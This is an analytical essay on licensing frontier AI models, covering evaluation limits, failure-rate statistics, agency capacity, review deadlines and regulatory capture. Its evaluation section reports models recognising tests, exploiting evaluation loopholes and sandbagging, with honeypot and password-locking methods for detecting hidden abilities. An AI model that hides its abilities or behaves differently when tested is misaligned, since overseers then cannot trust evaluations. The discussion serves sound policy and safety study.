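For misuse, though, Larch's testers only need to be better than any attacker at bringing out the model's dangerous abilities, even if they don't find its absolute limit. They can use a version without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished model. Barnett and Thiergart think that this could work in principle, especially against amateurs, but that current evaluations fall well short. Outdoing a government with its own experts would be much harder.

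The testers' advantage also depends on security. If somebody steals the model, or Larch publishes its parameters, attackers can retrain it as the testers did and take as long as they like. The same test results could therefore justify selling access to a model but not publishing its parameters. An agency would have to consider the security inspection together with the evaluations, because a failed inspection would make the evaluations less convincing.

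The problem is worse if the danger comes from the model acting on its own. The agency would then need to know everything the model can do, including things its testers never managed to bring out, and what it tends to do when nobody is directing it. Researchers sometimes set up a "honeypot", a situation in which the model appears to have a chance to cause harm unnoticed. If the model takes the chance, they have found a problem, but a model that behaves well may either be trustworthy or have recognized the test.

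Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, researchers have also observed "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on an evaluation than it could. Ordinary measurement errors might affect safe and dangerous models alike, but a model that hides its abilities is probably one the agency most needs to identify.

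Further training can sometimes reveal what a model can do. To find out whether Larch's model has a hidden ability to hack, testers could train it on known software flaws and see how quickly it improves. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply examples, so it would not help with kinds of attack that nobody has discovered.

Test results can also mislead without any concealment. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

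The evidence for a license to train a model would have to show even more, because the agency would have to judge abilities the model doesn't have yet. Developers look for "precursor" abilities, simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Larch might stop for a safety review once its model could write simple attack programs, expecting the model to need much more training before it could attack a power company. But the two abilities could appear close together, or at the same time if both result from a more general improvement. Barnett and Thiergart say a good record of past forecasts would justify some confidence, but no such record exists, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

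### How many clean trials would be enough

In some industries, a manufacturer has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Larch could try to do the same by showing that its safeguards fail less than once in a million harmful requests. If they fail with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, Larch needs to bring this probability down to 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. It would need about 300 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, and about three million to rule out one in a million.

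Three million patients would be far too many for a drug trial, but Larch could send its model three million requests automatically. The difficulty is that the formula makes assumptions that are reasonable for patients in a well-designed trial and mostly false for AI:

- The trials have to be independent. Three million rewordings of the same thousand requests may tell Larch little more than the original thousand.
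- The requests have to resemble the ones the model will face after release. Attackers don't choose requests at random. They look for one that works, and can then share it with everyone.
- The system has to stay the same, but Larch will keep updating the model and connecting it to new tools.
- Somebody has to recognize every failure, which may take an expert when the answer is about advanced biology.
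- The model has to behave as it would outside the test.

Even if all these assumptions held, a failure rate of one in a million might not be low enough. An attacker who automated a million independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The agency also cares about the chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe, which is different from the chance that one request gets past the safeguards. The earlier example of a developer that could not pay for its accidents put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent per release. To show by this method that the chance was below that level, the agency would have to observe about 3,000 independent releases without a catastrophe, which is impossible. It would instead have to judge Larch's argument about how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it, and any number attached to that argument would partly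 be a guess. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors.

### What an imperfect test is worth

A test can be useful without proving that a model is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of the models submitted to an agency are dangerous, and that the agency's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones. Of the 865 that passed, 10 would be dangerous, or about 1 percent instead of 5.

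| | Passes the test | Flagged by the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe models | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2 percent. A model that passes is less than a quarter as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test. If the agency refused every flagged model, it would cut dangerous releases from 50 to 10. So a test can be useful even if it can't prove that a model is safe.

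The same numbers also support the critics. A 1.2 percent chance is about 1 in 86, which is high if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people. The agency would also have kept 95 safe models off the market. Only about 30 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, so it would make more sense to examine them further than to refuse them all.

A license could also make people careless. Larch might monitor its users less closely after a pass, and hospitals might put off fixing their software. The test cuts the number of dangerous releases to a fifth, so society would be worse off than with no test if this carelessness made each remaining release more than five times as harmful. That would be a large effect, but the risk of carelessness is why Barnett and Thiergart worry about a "false sense of security."

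Nobody knows whether a test actually catches 80 percent of dangerous models. To measure this, researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous. They could build some, for example by hiding an ability behind a password, but a model that had learned during training to hide an ability might do it differently. If the test caught only 20 percent, which the license would not show, 40 dangerous models would pass along with the 855 safe ones. A licensed model would then have about a 4.5 percent chance of being dangerous, hardly better than the original 5 percent.

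If a second test was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the chance that a model that passed both was dangerous would fall to about 0.26 percent, but a second test that missed the same dangers would add little or nothing. An agency would therefore do better to use testers with different methods than to repeat the same test, though each additional test would also delay some safe models. The same reasoning supports what Bengio and colleagues call defense in depth, in which several independent protections make up for one another's weaknesses.

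### Licensing without proof of safety

The agency could license the process instead of certifying the outcome. An inspector can check whether a company meets Anderljung and colleagues' conditions for a development license, such as protection against theft and a register of safety incidents. The agency could also verify that Larch carried out the tests it promised and that someone with the power to stop the release read the results. This would prevent some carelessness, but a company could follow a good process and still release a dangerous model.

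Koonin thinks safety tests as a condition of release are unlikely to work, because the risks are broad, people use models flexibly and the technology changes fast. The confidential supervision he prefers would also let the government require a company to reduce a risk before it caused a public crisis. That power is close to licensing, because if officials could order Larch to fix a problem before releasing its model, Larch would in effect need their permission whenever they found one. Koonin also warns that documentation requirements can turn into "compliance theater", which is a danger for process licenses too.

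Supporters can also put the burden of proof on the applicant, as drug approval does. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to have outside experts review them. Developers would publish these documents unless doing so would alert criminals to new methods. Development and certain deployments would stop if the tests showed an unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

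Barnett and Thiergart also believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that work on high-risk systems should continue only if the assumptions very probably hold. Applied strictly, their proposal would stop development of these systems until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, but it is a different policy from the one Altman described to the Senate. Anyone who wants a license that companies can get has to accept evidence weaker than proof.

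*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard, the "Validity Case". The evidence required would depend on what the company claims, how severe and how reversible the errors could be, and what alternatives exist. A completed checklist would not be enough. The developer would have to provide evidence of the model's abilities and known limits, and whoever deployed it would have to show that it suited the people and setting involved. This would divide the burden sensibly, since Larch can't know every customer's circumstances, but an assessor would still have to decide how much evidence is enough when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

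According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A license could make this approach compulsory by requiring strong evidence either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the company's safeguards work. The agency would then depend more on red teams, despite their limitations, but it would not have to ban every model whose abilities were uncertain.

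Better tests would help officials estimate a model's risk, but officials would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful product. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking developers' own decisions about acceptable risk before release, and the US government had no settled release standard when it restricted models in 2026.

Licensing might also lead to better tests, as drug approval did by making companies run more experiments. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than the agency's decision. But they also show that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that work at the National Cancer Institute strongly influenced the agency's system of testing drugs in phases, so demand from drug companies only partly explains the better tests.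 Koonin similarly thinks companies will invest too little in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because everyone shares the benefits. He expects progress in the field to make oversight easier and wants public funding for it.

A license could even encourage bad tests, because an applicant wants to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to build the most powerful hacking system it can around its own model. If the system worked, the developer might be unable to stop others from doing the same, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that criminals could use. They therefore want outsiders to lead red teaming, though they caution that outsiders' funding can raise questions too.

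They would also change the purpose of red teaming. They think people can always misuse a model, so they want testers to find out which new attacks it makes possible and warn the people who have to defend against them, which testers can do without certifying the model.

### Principles or detailed rules

A licensing law could require only that frontier models be "safe and secure", or it could specify the tests a developer has to run and the scores the model must not reach. Schuett and colleagues call these principle-based and rule-based regulation, and place them at two ends of a spectrum. Compared with principles, detailed rules make it clearer what companies have to do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they adapt less well to new circumstances, go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

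The GPT-4 Turbo case shows how badly a detailed rule could go wrong. If a law had required developers to use the original version of the hacking test, the model would have scored 5 percent and its developer would have complied fully. A principle requiring adequate methods for bringing out a model's abilities would have let the agency ask for the better software once it existed. But the developer could reasonably have complained that nobody had told it what "adequate" meant.

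Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently building up the government's expertise. They think the rules should probably become more detailed over time. They would keep requirements for evaluations and red teaming abstract for now, because the science is young and each company knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities. But they think reporting requirements can already be specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

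This advice depends on seven assumptions, which the paper lists:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are in the best position to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
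- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If some of these are wrong, more detailed rules might be better. The third and fourth are awkward together because they give the most freedom to companies that have reasons to misuse it. Schuett and colleagues rely on close supervision to prevent this, so much depends on whether regulators can tell a good safety practice from a bad one.

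The last assumption is also more doubtful for licensing than for other kinds of regulation. A company that must publish a safety policy can revise it if the regulator objects, but Larch might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before learning that the agency interprets "safe" differently. The agency could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests with Larch before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, while keeping the right to add new ones if researchers discover a serious gap.

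American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues recount that regulators first imposed specific requirements on power plants, which were burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and then moved toward principles from the 1990s. But those regulators initially knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. An AI agency would start out knowing less than the industry, so it could not write good detailed rules.

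*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) helps to separate what an agency could require now from what it would have to leave open. It surveys unresolved questions at each stage of managing risk, from planning to reducing it. Some are unresolved because there is no scientific agreement, some because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management methods, and some because companies don't do what experts already agree on. By design, the survey proposes no solutions.

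One of its examples again involves the problem of a product with no fixed use. Under established safety standards, a company should first state what its product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, because a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. But they also find that most organizations don't systematically list possible misuses, and that the use of standard documents describing a model's purpose and limits is uneven.

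A license could quickly change the second of these. An agency could refuse to consider Larch's application until it included a written list of foreseeable misuses, even though the list would be incomplete. But the agency could not settle a scientific disagreement about capability tests by imposing a requirement. If it wrote one side's preferred test into a detailed rule, developers would have to keep using that test after researchers had found a better one.

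## Whether a government agency could do the work

Larch could list the foreseeable misuses in a few weeks, but somebody in the government would then have to read the list and notice what was missing. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its own rules "state capacity", and it depends on staff, expertise, money, equipment and speed. The closest US equivalent to an AI licensing agency is a testing office that gets $10 million a year from Congress and has no power to stop a release.

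### The tasks and what they take

Guha and colleagues write that a licensing agency would have to define criteria, approve licenses, watch for violations and revoke licenses. If it also inspected companies, it would have five tasks, each with different requirements.

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | AI researchers, weapons experts, lawyers | Enough to try out new tests | Developers' earlier results, classified information |
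| Reviewing applications | Testers, biologists, hacking specialists | Enough to run the model many times and train it further | The model, including a version without safeguards |
| Inspecting | Security engineers | Little | Data centers, records, employees |
| Monitoring | Analysts, some testers | Enough to repeat tests as methods improve | Incident reports, major updates |
| Revoking | Investigators, lawyers | Little | Evidence that would stand up in court |

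The government already has some of this access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A licensing law would make this cooperation mandatory and give the results legal force. At present, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, nobody in the government or at the companies has to act on what CAISI finds.

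Computing power would be a small part of the agency's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP budgets about $5.7 million for computing, or 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $130 million at the rental rates used earlier. Testing is cheaper because the agency only has to run the model and perhaps train it a little further. But 8 percent may be too low for long tasks, since a tight limit on computation can hide what a model can do.

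Staff are harder to get. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. In its 2027 budget request, NIST plans salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for most of the scientists and engineers it wants to add to CAISI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at a private company, as FedScoop reported.

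### What the testing offices have now

By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of that of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer puts it at $15 million because it includes a loan from a government technology fund, and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

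AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory. NIST has 93 posts for all its work on AI, including CAISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. That is a respectable record for an office founded in 2023, though several evaluations may concern the same model. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. In June, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

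According to NIST's budget request, CAISI expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if its budget rose from $11 million to $27 million, and four if it didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released Mythos, Fable, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by the summer of 2026. At that pace, one report on each of their releases would take up CAISI's whole output for the year. Published reports cover only part of CAISI's testing, but an agency that refused a license would need a written analysis at least as thorough as a published report.

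The FDA has well over 10,000 employees and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more than 2,000, but they oversee many more companies and products than a frontier AI agency would. IFP's $84 million would pay for fewer than 200 people after computing, contracts and overhead. That estimate covers testing, standards and analysis, so a licensing agency would also need inspectors and lawyers, though it might still be a small fraction of the FDA's size.

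### What the FDA's experience shows

Guha and colleagues doubt that money is the only obstacle. They find no agency well placed to audit AI systems and expect the government to struggle to hire and keep technical experts. They also advise against creating "a new super-agency for AI." Many risky uses of AI already have a regulator that knows the field, and a single licensing agency might lack that knowledge or duplicate the existing regulators' work.

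Suppose a hospital uses Larch's model to help read scans. The FDA would approve the medical product, and the AI agency would license the model inside it. If Larch then changed the model to stop hackers from misusing it, the AI agency might welcome the change while the FDA worried that the model had become worse at finding tumors. Somebody would have to decide which agency's approval came first.

The FDA also has the longest experience approving AI. Guha and colleagues report that it approved 63 medical devices with AI in 2018, 77 in 2019, 102 in 2020 and 115 in 2021. Its list for 2022, last updated that October, included another 91. In January 2025, the FDA put the total at more than 1,000.

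Updates are harder for the FDA to handle than the number of devices. Makers of medical AI need to keep adjusting their systems, but the approval process was designed for equipment that changes less often. The agency has therefore explored letting a company describe certain future updates in its first application and make them later without applying again. Guha and colleagues say this approach would cover limited updates over time, but not changes that adapt a device to a new setting or patient population.

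This record is more encouraging than Guha and colleagues suggest. The FDA nearly doubled its yearly approvals in three years, which shows that an existing regulator can learn to deal with AI. But its reviewers already understood medicine, and each device had a stated purpose. An AI agency could use the same kind of plan for Larch's routine safety fixes. Using such a plan for an update that let the model run programs by itself would be risky, because nobody could describe in advance everything the update would make possible.

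### The cost of waiting

Smith suggests that speed may be a licensing agency's most important attribute. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have sped up reviews partly by relying on less evidence. An AI licensing agency under pressure to work quickly could also rely on less evidence.

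Dean Ball argued in a June 2026 essay, quoted by Willison (2026), that delay hurts developers commercially. Frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, and developers recoup "a significant fraction" of that cost in the few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," Ball wrote. News that OpenAI had hired him broke about a week before Willison quoted the essay.

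Suppose, with invented numbers, that competitors will catch up with Larch four months after it finishes training its model. Larch could earn $500 million a month before they catch up and $200 million a month afterwards. A one-month review would cost it $500 million, a quarter of what it could have earned while ahead. A ten-month review would cost it $3.2 billion and last until after competitors had caught up.

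This calculation assumes that Larch's competitors don't have to wait. If they all faced a one-month review, Larch would still have a four-month lead, but it would start a month later. Larch would have to finance its costs for longer and its customers would lose a month's use of the model, but it would avoid most of the loss. Ball's argument is therefore strongest when reviews are unpredictable, or when a competitor is in a country that doesn't require a license.

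Delay can also make people less safe. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap held and Larch's model spent ten months in review, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear three or four months before Larch's was approved. Defenders may also need the new model. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

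### When a deadline passes

A law could set a deadline for the agency's decision. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Compliance is voluntary. A licensing law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline.

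If Larch could release the model once the review time ran out, an understaffed agency would end up approving models it had not examined. Companies might also submit thousands of pages to use up that time. If Larch had to keep waiting, the government could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason, which matters for the question of political control.

In American drug regulation, the effect of FDA delay depends on the stage. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA objects. But if the FDA misses its target date for deciding whether the company can sell the drug, the company has to keep waiting. The difference makes sense because testing a drug exposes far fewer people to it than selling it does.

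A similar distinction would suit frontier models. After 30 days without a decision, Larch could offer the model to customers it had vetted, but a general release would still need approval. Publishing the model's parameters should always need an explicit decision, since Larch could not take them back. The law could allow the agency one extension if it named the unfinished test.

Deadlines also require more staff than the average workload would. If the agency received 20 applications a year and each took 12 testers four weeks, about 21 testers could do the work, assuming each worked 46 weeks a year. But if four companies applied in the same month, the agency would need 48 testers to finish on time. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per tester, they would cost $16.8 million a year, which is more than CAISI's entire budget for 2026. Many of them would have time for other work in quieter months.

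Companies would also need to know the criteria in advance to prepare for such a short review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it to the public.

### Few applicants, fees and practice

These sums are small for the companies involved. If fees from 20 applications a year funded an $84 million agency, each fee would be $4.2 million, or about 3 percent of the lowest cost estimate for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already charge fees to the companies they regulate. Fees would make the agency less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry. The agency would also still need the companies' help to understand their models, and such reliance is one way regulatory capture can begin.

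The low cost also depends on how many models need a license. Guha and colleagues expect that number to grow as developers learn to build capable models more cheaply, and frequent renewals would add to the work. If the threshold fell with the cost of training, smaller companies would also need licenses, and a $4.2 million fee could be prohibitive for them. The reply that only a few companies would need a license is therefore strongest when the law covers only the leading developers.

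Another reply is that an agency becomes competent by doing the work, and CAISI's 40 evaluations support this. An agency can also get outside help. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centers that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for funding.

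The testing methods still need work. In November 2026, NIST asked the public to comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, its draft guidance for testing how much AI helps people do things. ("SI," for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) A licensing agency could start with drafts like this one and improve them as it reviewed real applications, but its early mistakes would hurt the first applicants.

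An agency can also easily lose experienced staff. ABC News reports that CAISI's director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that other staff have left. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would make the agency more stable and help it attract talent. One bill would raise its funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorize $100 million.

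### An existing agency or a new one

In 2024, Smith considered giving AI licensing to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency or commission, and thought none was perfect. Commerce had experience with export controls and was building its ability to test models. It was also about to receive developers' reports on large training runs, which would have helped it identify who needed a license. Commerce lost that last advantage in January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order that required the reports.

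The Commerce Department also exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety, according to Transformer. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists both secure deployment and support for AI adoption across the US economy among CAISI's focus areas. An office with both aims might hesitate to refuse a license to a successful American company.

The Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. These would help it test whether a model reveals information about weapons, and *Certified Safe* placed its hypothetical agency in the department. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department's expertise would be less useful for judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

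A new commission could concentrate on AI, but it would have to hire its entire staff when existing offices are already short of experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues for a new center on the grounds that CAISI lacks the resources and power to deal with the most advanced threats. Giving CAISI more money and legal authority would address the same problem sooner.

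The June order instead gave the National Security Agency the power both to set the standard for dangerous hacking ability and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency could catch its errors. Separating the two jobs would help, but the extra steps would take time.

One office could also test models for several regulators. IFP notes that existing law lets other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI. The FDA could use the results for medical products while CAISI or its successor handled hacking and weapons. This would avoid some of the duplication that worries Guha and colleagues, but the agencies would still have to settle disagreements such as the one over the hospital's model.

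Guha and colleagues object partly to adopting heavy regulation immediately, and suggest that governments first try regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision before release. Carpenter and Ezell also want governments to gain experience with lighter rules. More staff and a few years of practice would answer much of this criticism, but Guha and colleagues also expect developers abroad to avoid the license, and neither would prevent that.

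Ball's objection to delay applies to the license itself, because even an excellent agency would make companies wait. Supporters can reduce the burden with a short, predictable deadline, but a shorter deadline limits what the agency can find out before it decides.

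## Capture by industry and the effect on competition

An established developer can keep selling its old models while it waits for a license to release a new one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Critics of licensing often combine this complaint about the cost of entering the market with a complaint about regulatory capture, that the established companies would come to steer the agency.

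Regulatory capture and reduced competition can occur separately. An agency free of industry influence still makes entry harder if it requires expensive tests. A captured agency might approve every application with little review, which would help newcomers but leave the public unprotected. The two problems also need different remedies. Exemptions and cheaper applications lower the cost of entry, but they don't change who works at the agency or where it gets its information.

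### What a license costs a newcomer

If tests, security checks, paperwork and fees came to $5 million per license regardless of model size, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.25 percent to that of a $2 billion run. The developer of the larger model probably also applies more often, and can reuse much of its security plan and many of its tests.

A high threshold keeps the cost of a license small relative to the cost of training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, at least initially, and estimated that a run that size would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing. A $5 million license would add at most about 5 percent to that, and developers below the threshold would pay nothing. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a company with a $10 million training run would also need a license, which would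 raise its costs by half. At 10^24, the license would cost five times as much as the training. An agency that lowers its threshold therefore also has to make applying cheaper.

The $5 million application cost doesn't include the cost of waiting for a decision. A newcomer that spends $15 million a month on staff and rented chips would lose $45 million during a three-month review, nine times the cost of the application. A refusal would also hurt a newcomer more, because it might bankrupt a company with a single model, while a company with five products might lose only one of them. If the agency refused one application in ten, the newcomer's investors would want a higher return for taking that risk. Clear criteria and quick decisions would probably help newcomers more than a lower fee.

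Anderljung and colleagues tentatively expect licensing to help small companies that build applications on somebody else's model, because they could build with more confidence if the developer had already dealt with the main dangers. That is plausible, but these companies would also have fewer suppliers to choose from if the license requirement kept developers out of the market.

### How companies could come to steer the agency

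The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, when he argued that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. One of his examples was the federal board that licensed American airlines, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most people who warn about capture in AI have this kind of case in mind. Researchers now also use the term for companies that get rules weakened or left unenforced.

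Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives their counts for the most common answers, with hypothetical examples of how each might affect a license.

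| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuade officials which dangers are worth testing for |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby for an exemption from a costly requirement |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund the researchers whom the agency consults |
| Information management | 9 | Leave an awkward test result out of its application |
| Status | 7 | Rely on its engineers' prestige to win an argument about safety |
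| Media capture | 7 | Encourage news coverage that blames the agency for delays |

These figures show what worried the interviewees, not how often companies succeed. The sample was small and not random, and the printed list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did the work at RAND, whose president, Matheny, had called for a licensing regime the year before. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it had.

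The interviews give little support to the fear that companies want strict rules to keep rivals out. Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed effects on competition. One of the three, an economist, said that barriers to entry were irrelevant for "billion-dollar training runs." Another said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to seek protection for them. That second reason is less convincing now, because Ball's 2026 complaint about losing weeks of a developer's most profitable months describes a lead that a company might well want to protect.

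The most obvious route to capture is regulators' reliance on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. An agency reviewing Larch's model would start with Larch's account of what the model can do. But regulators already have this problem without licensing, and a licensing requirement would let the agency demand the test results and check them. Wei and colleagues also list reporting and monitoring requirements among the remedies for this kind of influence.

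Officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. Wei and colleagues mention a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Interviewees disagreed about whether such moves were already a problem, but several expected more of them once one official's reading of a rule could decide a company's future. An examiner who wants a job at a company they examine has a reason to be lenient, though a reputation for finding flaws others missed might help them get hired more than leniency would.

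Large companies that influence licensing standards could use them to raise the cost of entry for competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up. For example, a rule that every applicant must have a security team of at least 50 people would cost nothing to a large company that already has 60. The rule might also improve security. To tell whether it was there for safety or to keep out rivals, someone would have to find out whether a team of 15 could protect a smaller company equally well.

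Industry can influence regulators without bribing or even lobbying them. *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses mathematical models to study the incentives of AI regulators, notes that the people qualified to regulate an industry often come from it, so regulators and companies may share a mistaken view of the risks. R Street, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in a well-known theory of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. Sincere campaigners could likewise win a licensing requirement that mainly helps large developers. This is a reason to check who benefits from a rule, but it doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong about the danger.

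Other industries might also try to influence the agency. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. Lawyers, for instance, might press the agency to refuse Larch a license for a model that gives good legal advice.

### What would count as proof

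In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the FDA historian Carpenter and the Harvard historian David Moss define capture strictly, as regulation that consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the industry's. According to Philip Wallach's review, they add that this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself," and complain that most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to prove the cause.

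Anyone who claims that an agency has been captured has to say what the public interest required, show that the agency departed from it in the industry's favor, and show that the industry's own efforts were the reason. The first step is hard because people disagree about the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 goals. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose that Congress wrote into the law as the standard. A licensing statute that stated its purpose clearly would make capture easier to detect.

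If the agency licensed all four established developers and turned down three newcomers, the cause could be capture, but the newcomers may also have had worse security. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to compare applications of similar quality, or find a requirement that the agency changed at a company's request without good evidence for the change. Research on other industries often lacks such evidence. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, describes generations of studies that found partial correlations between agencies' decisions and industry interests, which are not enough to establish that capture occurred or how far it went.

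Susan Webb Yackee's *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* examined FDA rulemaking and found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured if they had failed to get what they wanted. Wei and colleagues suspect that some accusations of capture in AI are also self-serving, and cite warnings from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The firm had also promised money to political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology regulation.

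Lobbying that has not changed any policy is only an attempt at regulatory capture. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan went too far in 2023 when they wrote, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that the lobbying for a licensing regime could itself "be seen as regulatory capture." They had good reason to be wary of the attempt, though, since OpenAI was asking for a rule that would also bind its competitors.

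A license can be worth having even if industry partly captures it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. If a license would prevent $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion, and industry influence lets half of that harm through, society still gains $3 billion. If influence lets $9 billion through, society loses $1 billion. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer than weak capture. Someone who opposes licensing because of capture has to argue that capture would be strong in the case of AI.

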